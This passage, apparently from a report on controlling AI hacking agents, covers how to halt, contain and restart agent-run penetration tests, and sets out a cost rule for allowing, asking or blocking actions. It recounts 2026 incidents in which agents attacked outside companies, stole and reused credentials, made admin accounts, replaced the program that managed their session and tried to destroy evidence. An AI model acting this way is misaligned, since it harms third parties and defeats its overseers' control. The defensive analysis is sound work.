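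AISI received its alert on a Tuesday morning and ended its runs within an hour, but by then the attacks on outsiders had gone on for up to three days. Responding twice as fast would have saved at most half an hour out of roughly 73 hours, while a tripwire that detected the first attack on an outsider could have saved days.

### OpenAI's new deadlines

OpenAI has since set deadlines for responding to its chain-of-thought monitors. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page people at any hour, and whoever answers may end the experiment. If the paged teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

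If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the order to pause comes an hour after the alert. A page should usually arrive much sooner than that, so an hour is a cautious assumption for testing the rules against the July timings:

| Case | The hour would end at | Too late to prevent | In time to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July, if a monitor had flagged the upload immediately | 05:35 | The theft and sharing of the passwords | The first command on a production machine, ten and a half hours later |
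| 19 July, counting from the real alert | 13:03 | Whatever set off the alert | The reading of 956 secrets and everything after it |
| AISI, 28 July | An hour after the alert | Up to three days of earlier activity | Little, because AISI was already this fast |

A halt within these deadlines would have prevented most of the damage on 19 July, and probably the break-in at Hugging Face if a monitor had noticed the upload. It would come too late to protect a password that an agent can steal in three minutes.

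Under the new rule, the responders on 27 June would have needed grounds for continuing, which is a considerable improvement. But they could still have called the port-sweep alert a false positive because it came from a known hacking test. The rule would have stopped that run only if "false positive" means that the flagged action was permitted, because the sweep was not permitted.

The rules also set no time limit for detection or enforcement. The first 30 minutes start only when a monitor raises a concern. OpenAI describes these deadlines for its chain-of-thought monitors, but the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a separate security tool. OpenAI is writing a broader protocol for anything that automated monitoring or an employee notices, which could close that gap if it has the same deadlines.

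### When nobody answers

The person paged may be asleep or have no signal, so the harness needs a default for when nobody responds. If nobody has chosen one, the agent usually continues. OpenAI is building a system that ends an evaluation when paged staff don't respond within "a short period of time", but it hasn't published how long that is.

The operator and the client can work out a suitable length by turning the earlier formula around:

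longest acceptable delay = further actions the client can tolerate / actions per minute

If the client can tolerate ten more calls after an alert, a person has ten minutes to respond to a single agent making one call a minute. With ten such agents, the person has one minute, and hardly anyone can read an alert, understand it and respond in that time. The harness should pause a fast group of agents as soon as the alert goes off and let a person decide whether they may resume. If the client can't tolerate even one more action, the tripwire has to be a gate.

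Ending the run is a reasonable default in a capability evaluation, because the evaluator can repeat it. On a client's live network, it is usually better to pause the agent and cut off its network access, because pausing keeps a record of what the agent was changing.

A time limit on the whole test is a weak substitute. Escape stops an assessment at its maximum duration, but customers can't set that below six hours, which is longer than OpenAI took to begin halting its runs on 19 July.

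### What keeps running after the agent stops

Ending the model's run prevents new tool calls, but it doesn't stop or undo everything that earlier calls started. The agents of 2026 left a lot behind, as the table's examples show. These come from OpenAI's technical report unless another source is listed.

| What a halt must reach | Example | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands | A script on Hugging Face's machines that fetched new orders every five seconds | Ending the script on each machine and blocking its source of orders |
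| Remote sessions | A server outside both companies that agents had connected to Hugging Face's private network | Disconnecting it from the private network's side |
| Scheduled or self-restarting jobs | A fleet of programs on eleven Hugging Face machines that restarted themselves, according to noze | Removing whatever restarts them, then the programs |
| Credentials | Artifactory access tokens valid for a year | Revoking them and replacing any key that can make more |
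| Accounts the agent created | 22 administrator accounts on Artifactory | Deleting them |
| Other agents | 311 Artifactory repositories that agents used to pass messages | Stopping every agent that could read them and closing the channel |
| Published material | A malicious software image stored under a trusted name | Removing it and checking who has used it |

Credentials are often the hardest part of a halt. On 19 July, agents became administrators again by using leftover keys, including the one Artifactory uses to sign its administrator tokens. Revoking the old tokens would not have kept the agents out, because they could make new ones with that key, so the server needed a new signing key.

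Short-lived credentials are a good safeguard. If a password expires after 15 minutes and only the harness can renew it, the agent's access ends soon after a halt even if nobody revokes it. The safeguard fails when the agent can issue credentials itself, as it could at Hugging Face, where it had also taken a signing key.

A halt also has to cover changes to the network. On 19 July, agents created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud that may have exposed internal systems to the internet. An entry point like this stays open after the agent stops, so a stranger could still find it.

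Stopping one agent may also leave its tools for the next. OpenAI says a GPT-5.6 Sol agent in AISI's test used a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the same model registered accounts with six companies that provide domain names or network tunnels, and got past four CAPTCHA tests. AISI's staff could isolate their own machines within an hour, but accounts like these are on services that AISI doesn't run. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there.

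Published material can stay online much longer. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how agents stored pieces of attack code in almost a million links made with a public link shortener. The links were still online more than two months later. Some of the code contained Hugging Face's keys, which no longer worked because Hugging Face had revoked them in July. Revoking a leaked credential is therefore more urgent than removing every copy of it.

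Commercial stop switches mostly control the runs. Escape offers a switch for a customer's whole organization, which cancels all running assessments and, until someone turns it off, blocks new ones and skips scheduled ones. Customers can also cancel a single assessment, but the others continue, which matters if one agent has found a password that the others could use. Escape's guide to these controls doesn't describe removing anything from the target, so a client would still need a list of what the agent had changed there.

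The switch also has to be out of the agent's reach. On 19 July, one agent replaced the program that managed its session on a test machine with a session of its own. A stop command sent through the original program might then have had no effect. Cutting the machine's network connection at a separate firewall, or switching off the virtual machine from its host, doesn't need the agent's cooperation.

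### Stopping halfway through a change

Neither pausing nor terminating an agent stops a script already running on another machine, so the choice between them can make little difference to the target. Freezing the agent's virtual machine stops the commands running there and preserves their memory for investigators, but does not affect a remote server.

Either kind of halt can cause damage if it arrives during a change. In the invented engagement, suppose the client lets the agent alter a settings file on the web server at 10.0.5.12 to prove a flaw. The agent saves a copy, replaces the file, and plans to restore the original two calls later. If the operator halts the agent in between, the website may stay broken or keep a weakness that a real intruder can use. An interrupted database change can also leave records locked so the client's staff can't use them.

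The harness can reduce this risk by requiring a way to undo a change before allowing it. For the settings file, it would store the saved copy and the command that restores it. After a halt, the harness or a person runs that command without involving the model. Letting the agent clean up would give it more access just after it had broken the rules, and it might also remove evidence.

When a change can't easily be reversed, it may be safer to refuse new calls and give the current call a short deadline to finish. But if the current call is copying customer records or attacking a company that never agreed to a test, the harness should cut the connection immediately, because the harm grows every second. An operator can't work this out during an emergency, so the harness should record whether each call that changes something is safe to interrupt.

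### Keeping the evidence

Responders should isolate whatever the agent made, copy it, and only then delete it, because the copies may show who else needs help. The agents had used a public account at another company to store files. Responders preserved files from that account, and among them were the Hugging Face credentials that revealed OpenAI's part in the attack. If OpenAI had emptied the account instead, connecting the two incidents might have taken longer.

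Hugging Face benefited in the same way. In a passage Schneier quotes, the company says that while it was working to stop the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside machine they had used as a base. Those logs made the detailed reconstruction possible. They also helped with containment, because the agents had encrypted much of what they took. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators could read the rest once they had reproduced the agents' encryption key. A company that revokes only the credentials it finds in plain text may leave most of the stolen ones working.

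Isolation comes first so that copying evidence does not prolong the attack. Once a machine has no network connection, someone can spend an hour copying its disk and memory. Agents may also destroy evidence, and Swarm traces reports that some agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included the monitoring tool's own credentials.

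### Who may order a halt

It makes sense to let any one of several people stop an agent without seeking agreement, because a mistaken halt usually wastes some time and perhaps a login session, while a mistaken decision to continue can lead to the loss of another company's data. OpenAI's paged responders can now end an experiment themselves. The company also plans to specify who decides about isolating systems, notifying outsiders and approving a restart, which suggests that these responsibilities were unclear in June and July.

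The target's owner also needs the power to halt the test, because the owner may notice a failing server before the operator does. The European Central Bank's rules already give this power to the tested firm's control team, but phoning the testers takes time. With Escape, the client's administrators control the organization-wide switch and can cancel a single assessment through an API. A client could connect its own alarms to that API so that, for example, a login to the payroll database would stop the test automatically.

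As an outsider, Hugging Face could cut off access to its own network but couldn't stop agents running at OpenAI. Its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server, but the two companies made the connection only when they compared findings on 20 July.

Operators could make this easier by having the outbound proxy add a name and an emergency number to every web request, so that anyone who found an unexpected attack in their logs would know whom to call. The label would disappear when an agent worked through someone else's machine, as OpenAI's agents did, so it would help most with simple mistakes, such as a redirect to the wrong company.

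### Conditions for restarting

When OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, agents were back on the internet by six minutes past midnight. There was a possible warning on the afternoon of 6 July, when OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory server. The timeline doesn't identify who made them. Staff may have been checking the repair, but if agents made the attempts, they were already looking for another way out before the tests resumed.

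After 19 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all and did not automatically clear even its lower-risk hacking tests. Each type of work needs its own approval, restrictions on network access and prompts, monitoring, and review. Confirming that everything has stopped can evidently take longer than stopping it. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, but it later identified one more version, which it shut down on 29 July.

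AISI now requires a justification for giving agents internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. It also checks that a task can be solved in the intended way, which removes one reason for agents to go elsewhere.

A client or evaluator could reasonably require the following before a restart:

- Someone can explain both how the agent got out of scope and why it tried.
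- Responders have removed what it left behind and replaced every credential it could have read.
- A tester who did not make the repair has tried the old route and similar ones.
- A tripwire now covers the behaviour, and a named person will answer it.
- The owners of all affected systems know what happened, and those whose systems remain in the test have agreed to continue.

The first condition alone should have delayed OpenAI's restart on 7 July, because the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Even after meeting all five conditions, a team can restart with one agent instead of hundreds, so that a mistake in the repair produces one call a minute while someone is watching closely.

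## Which actions should wait for a person?

Some violations do most of their harm within minutes, so a person can prevent them only by reviewing the call before it runs. But no operator can review every call, and the firms that sell hacking agents disagree about which ones should wait.

### Three competing answers

One answer is that no action should wait for a person, because hard technical limits make it safe for the agent to work freely within them. Shah, in *AI Pentesting*, presents such limits as Aikido's minimum standard. Agents "will drift eventually", so the network has to check every outgoing request against a list of permitted targets and block requests to anything else. Operators can watch the agent and stop it in an emergency, but Shah doesn't list any actions that need approval. XBOW similarly argues that Anthropic's agent, which published a malicious package on PyPI, could never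 have looked up PyPI's address on XBOW's network, so it wouldn't have mattered whether the agent treated the internet as real.

Others want a person to approve listed high-risk actions. Terra Security's *AI Pentesting Guardrails* describes agents that do reconnaissance and harmless tests on their own but hand a human tester anything that might disrupt production or touch sensitive data. Cloud Security Alliance's *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026) goes further and calls for approval of every ambiguous or high-risk action, and of everything an agent does after breaking in.

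The third answer is continuous human supervision. The lowest of the four autonomy levels in OWASP's testing standard comes closest. At that level, a person chooses the target, the technique and the settings, and the agent may not chain one step to the next. In *Agentic AI Pen Testing*, Kaplan (2026), who runs the testing company Synack, wants agents to do most of the searching and experienced researchers to confirm the findings and chain them into longer attacks.

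Hard limits don't depend on anyone's attention, but a list of addresses can't distinguish reading a helpdesk ticket from reassigning it. Supervision could catch both in principle, but in experiments people approved many of the harmful requests they were shown. With an approval list, people have less to review, so it matters a great deal which actions are on it.

### What the vendors say they do

The table compares the published policies of five firms, including CodeWall's *Guardrails* and Strobes' *Best Practices for AI Penetration Testing*. These policies are evidence of what the firms promise to do, but not of how well those measures work.

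| Action | Strobes | Terra Security | Sprocket Security | CodeWall | XBOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New target | A person reviews any move beyond the first system | Agent stays within the agreed systems | Agent logs it but doesn't test it | Agent refuses | Judge and fixed rules block it |
| Use of found credentials | Needs its own written authorization | Not covered | Agent pauses if it gains unexpected access | Agent must stay in scope | Judge blocks changes to accounts and credentials |
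| Production write | Forbidden unless agreed | A person approves | Only on test data the agent created | Only as far as the proof requires | Judge blocks destructive operations |
| Access to personal data | Agent stops and reports | A person reviews | Agent stops at proof and pauses on a possible breach | Not covered | Judge blocks sending data to third parties |
| Denial of service | Fixed rate limits, and a stop if the target struggles | A person reviews | Off by default | Agent avoids it | Customer sets load limits |

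These policies are weakest on found credentials, even though agents used stolen credentials to get deeper into other companies' systems in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents. Strobes has the clearest rule, which treats finding a password as one result and using it as a separate, riskier action. Whichever product a client buys, it should therefore write its own rule on found credentials.

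CodeWall can pause for approval before each phase of a test, or before risky commands such as password-guessing tools, but both features are off by default, so customers may never use them. It always blocks only the worst commands, such as wiping a disk. If a customer turns on phase approvals and nobody answers, CodeWall cancels the run after 24 hours. OWASP's *Safety Controls*, a non-binding guide to its standard, suggests waiting up to 15 minutes for approval of a medium-impact action and 30 for a high-impact one, and having an operator confirm the most serious actions live.

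XBOW's advice is also stricter than its marketing. Its article on legal boundaries recommends a mandatory review before an agent raises its privileges, moves to another machine, reads sensitive data or interacts with a production system. Its product page advertises "Fully autonomous attacks" and offers optional human approval of the first run. A customer could write the stricter rules into its contract, but should ask whether the product can enforce them.

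Claims to follow OWASP's standard need similar care. No organization certifies compliance, and vendors may assess themselves, according to *APTS*, OWASP's overview of the standard.

### The rule: allow, ask or block

An operator can choose between the three responses by comparing their expected costs. This takes five estimates:

- *p*, the probability that the action is a violation
- *L*, the harm if it is
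- *c*, the cost of asking, including the operator's time and the agent's wait
- *B*, the cost of blocking an action that was in fact permitted, such as a missed flaw
- *m*, the share of violations that the reviewer approves by mistake

| Response | Expected cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | pL | Harm from violations |
| Ask | c + pmL | The interruption, plus harm from violations the reviewer misses |
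| Block | (1 − p)B | Permitted work that the agent can't do |

Suppose a violation would cost $100,000, wrongly blocking an action $500, and asking a person $20. If an action has a 1% chance of being a violation, allowing it costs $1,000 on average and blocking it costs $495. Asking costs less than either, at $20 with a perfect reviewer and an average of $220 with one who misses a fifth of violations.

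At a 5% chance of a violation, asking the imperfect reviewer is no longer worthwhile. Asking now costs $1,020, nearly all of it from violations the reviewer lets through, while blocking the action costs $475.

In general, asking is cheaper than allowing when p is above c / ((1 − m)L), and cheaper than blocking when p is below (B − c) / (mL + B). With the same costs, this gives:

| Reviewer | Share of violations missed | Ask when p is between |
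|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0.0002 and 0.96 |
| Misses one in five | 20% | 0.00025 and 0.023 |
| As inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment | 86.4% | 0.0015 and 0.0055 |

A less reliable reviewer hardly changes the lower limit at first, but reduces the upper limit from 96% to about 2%. Above the upper limit, the operator should block the action without asking anyone.

If a reviewer misses one violation in five, asking them to approve dangerous and suspicious actions will let some violations through. Much published advice still treats asking as the cautious choice. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes a Microsoft system for supervising agents, instructs a model to require approval whenever it is unsure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sends every irreversible action to a person, however likely it is to be a violation. Both rules make sense if the reviewer is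 nearly perfect.

### What the rule assumes

The formula assumes the reviewer never refuses a permitted action. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people refused 8% to 14% of legitimate requests. If a reviewer who misses one violation in five also refuses a tenth of permitted actions, the range for asking becomes 0.0009 to 0.021. The lower limit more than triples, so the operator should allow more low-risk actions without asking.

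It also assumes that p is well calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the actions rated at 1% really are violations. The closest published rule, by dos Santos, requires calibration too. It compares the expected costs of reporting a suspected flaw, sending it to a person or discarding it, but it gives human review a fixed cost, as if the reviewer never made mistakes.

dos Santos also collects developers' own figures on two small decision models. On average, one model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 25 percentage points. The other was off by 47 points before an adjustment and by 8 afterwards. None of the figures comes from security testing. An average error of 8 points would be useless here, because the whole range for asking is little more than 2 points wide. It is safer to estimate p for each kind of action from past engagements than to trust a model's number for a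 single call.

A judge can still help sort the calls. If 0.1% of calls are violations, a call flagged by GLM-5.2 has about a 1.2% chance of being one, and an unflagged call about 0.014%. If each violation costs $100,000 and the reviewer misses one in five, the harness should ask the operator about flagged calls and allow unflagged ones. If 1% of calls are violations, the chances rise to 11% and 0.14%, so the harness should block flagged calls and ask the operator about all the others.

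Nobody could answer that many questions. The calculation also depends on each question costing the same, but once the operator has a backlog, agents sit idle and every new question costs more. If a call has a 0.14% chance of a violation, allowing it is cheaper than asking once a question costs more than about $110. The client would do better to reduce the harm, for example with a network limit, or to use an agent that breaks fewer rules.

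The rule also assumes that a block works. If the agent gets the same result another way, as one did at OpenAI on 9 July, the client loses the permitted work and still suffers the harm.

### One engagement, sorted

Suppose the client in the invented engagement also lets testers try default passwords and make reversible changes to files, but forbids any attempt to overload a server. As before, testers may reuse passwords they find, and the rules don't mention staff email.

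The table applies the rule to eleven actions, again with B at $500, c at $20 and a reviewer who misses one violation in five. The values of p and L are invented, so a client and an operator would have to agree on their own estimates before the test.

| Action | p | L | Cost to allow / ask / block | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the permitted range | 0.01% | $1,000 | $0.10 / $20 / $500 | **Allow.** The client agreed to it and it does little harm |
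| Try the default password at 10.0.5.12 | 0.1% | $5,000 | $5 / $21 / $500 | **Allow.** The rules name this technique |
| Read a database's version number | 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 / $20 / $500 | **Allow.** It proves the flaw without exposing anyone's data |
| Delete a test file the agent uploaded | 0.1% | $2,000 | $2 / $20 / $500 | **Allow.** The harness has a record of who made the file |
| Read one customer's record | 1% | $20,000 | $200 / $60 / $495 | **Ask.** The version number may already be proof enough |
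| Change a settings file on 10.0.5.12 | 2% | $10,000 | $200 / $60 / $490 | **Ask.** The site may break, though the harness can restore the file |
| Try an employee's password on the mail server | 30% | $50,000 | $15,000 / $3,020 / $350 | **Block, then ask the client.** The rules don't cover staff email |
| Scan reports.client.example, a newly found name | 20% | $100,000 | $20,000 / $4,020 / $400 | **Block, then ask the client.** Nobody has confirmed the owner |
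| Follow a redirect to client.helpdesk.example | 99% | $100,000 | $99,000 / $19,820 / $5 | **Block.** Another company runs it |
| Log in to the payroll database | 100% | $100,000 | $100,000 / $20,020 / $0 | **Block.** It is on the exclude list |
| Flood the web server with requests | 100% | $50,000 | $50,000 / $10,020 / $0 | **Block.** The rules forbid it |

The operator gets two questions from this list and the client gets two. Strobes would require human review more often, because its default policy sends every login attempt to a person, including the one with the default password, which the client has already authorized by name.

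### Harm that nobody can undo

Being able to undo a change can help more than having a person review it. The harness's saved copy of the settings file limits the possible harm to $10,000. Without that copy, a mistake might cost $100,000. Asking a reviewer would then cost $420 and blocking the action would cost $490, but blocking would be cheaper if the reviewer missed one violation in four instead of one in five.

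Whether an action should wait for a person depends on its impact as well as whether it can be undone. A port scan can't be undone, but it rarely hurts anyone. Reading an employee's messages leaves the mail server unchanged, yet the disclosure is permanent. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by both reversibility and impact, which handles these cases better than a list of irreversible actions.

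Expected cost is also a poor way to judge possible disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10,000, but losing $10 million might bankrupt a small client. Such a client can set L higher than the financial loss or forbid the action.

### People who never agreed to a test

A client can accept risks to its own server, but not to someone else's. The operator would therefore have to block an attack on another company's system even if the formula favoured it because the expected harm was small. Asking the operator or the client for approval wouldn't help, because neither can consent for the owner.

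Personal data is a harder case, because the client owns the database but the records describe customers who don't know about the test. Sprocket Security points out that OWASP's standard has no section on the custody of outsiders' data that an agent comes across by accident. The standard's "third party" requirements concern the vendor's suppliers. Sprocket proposes that software remove personal details and passwords from the report and keep one client's data out of another's test. These measures limit what happens after the agent has read a record, so customers are better protected if the agent proves the flaw without reading a real record, or uses a fake one that the client has planted.

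### Questions only the client can answer

For the mail server and the newly found name, the agent should ask the client rather than the operator. The operator has the same unclear rules as the agent and could only guess. The client can say what it permits, so m falls to nearly zero for that question. Even if reaching the client costs $100, that is less than the $350 or $400 lost by blocking the action permanently.

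*DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, separates missing permission from missing facts. An agent needs permission to open an employee's mailbox, for example, and only the client can give it. If it is unclear who runs reports.client.example, the operator may be able to find out from public registration records. The client can be wrong about facts, so its claim to own a server is weaker evidence than proof of ownership.

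The distinction also affects what the agent should do while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses mathematically when an agent should look for an answer and when it should ask a busy person. If sending a question is little trouble, the best policy is to ask immediately and keep searching until the answer comes. That works for finding out who owns a server, provided the search doesn't touch the server. It doesn't work for getting permission to access the mailbox, because an agent that searches for permission may only find an excuse to go ahead. The agent should leave the mailbox alone and test something else.

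A client's approval should cover only the action described in the request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes programming tools, including Codex, that prompt users to approve one specific extension of an agent's permissions. A client could similarly permit one login to one mailbox without letting the agent open any messages. Someone other than the agent should then add that permission to the scope file.

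### Do halts spoil the test's realism?

A real intruder doesn't wait for approval, so a client might object that a test that pauses often measures the wrong thing. Terra makes a related argument for testing live systems. A replica may differ from production in its settings, connections or amount of data, so a test there can miss serious flaws and report others that don't matter.

A pause delays the attack but doesn't change the system under attack. A client that wants a list of flaws therefore loses little, except the few attacks that fail when interrupted. Pauses matter more when the client wants to know how quickly its defenders notice an intruder, because a two-hour wait gives them two more hours to look. The client can avoid some waits by approving the likely steps in advance, and the test report should state how long the agent spent waiting. Even the TIBER-EU rules, which emphasize realism,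 allow halts.

Blocking an action reduces a test's realism more than pausing it does, because a block can cut off everything beyond that step. The client can restore some of that realism by giving the agent what the step would have produced. For example, if the agent may not use an employee's password, the client can supply a test account with the same rights so the agent can continue.

AWS disagrees with Terra about where to test. It recommends a copy of the production system, because its agent's tools may change an application's data or settings. Using a copy lowers L in the rule. If breaking the settings file would cost $500 on a copy, allowing the change costs $10 and asking costs $22, so the agent could go ahead without asking. The client could let the agent attack a copy freely and then confirm the important flaws on the live system with harmless proofs. Terra also supports testing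 in that order, although the first stage would still miss a flaw that exists only in production.

### What if nobody foresaw the action?

The opposite objection is that an approval list is too weak, because an agent may take a route that nobody thought of. XBOW itself raises this problem, and the 2026 incidents support the objection. Someone preparing a capture-the-flag exercise would probably not have thought to write a rule against publishing a Python package.

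Lists of commands are the most vulnerable to workarounds. CodeWall's approval list includes certain options of sqlmap, a standard tool for SQL injection, but an agent can write its own script that does the same thing. OWASP's guide warns that a list of permitted tools offers little protection if one of them can run any command.

A list of consequences stays useful longer than a list of specific actions. "Contacts a system that the client doesn't own" covers the Python package, the helpdesk redirect and many things nobody has tried yet. The list also needs a default for whatever it doesn't cover. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a gate that applies the rules forbidding actions, then the rules allowing them, and sends everything else to a person. Because reviewers can make mistakes, the default should depend on the possible harm. The harness can send an unfamiliar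 action on a permitted machine to a person, but it should block one that reaches a new system or can't be undone.

Clients can also weaken a good list by writing "ask" wherever the decision is difficult. In the simulated day Yan gave participants, every action involving private data went beyond the task. Yet 23 of the 35 people who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for such actions, and only 10 chose "never". Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 oversteps that went through. Some decisions are easier to get right before the test, when no agent is waiting for an answer.

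Even a complete list would judge actions one at a time, and small risks add up. A thousand permitted actions with an expected cost of $5 each cost as much as one action with an expected cost of $5,000. In OWASP's guide, a running risk score therefore halts the test when the total gets too high. Each action loses half its weight after about seven hours, and the total returns to zero after four hours without new risk. That works for server load, because a server recovers, but not for personal data, because a record the agent read yesterday is still disclosed today. The harness should count those records for the whole engagement and never reset the total.
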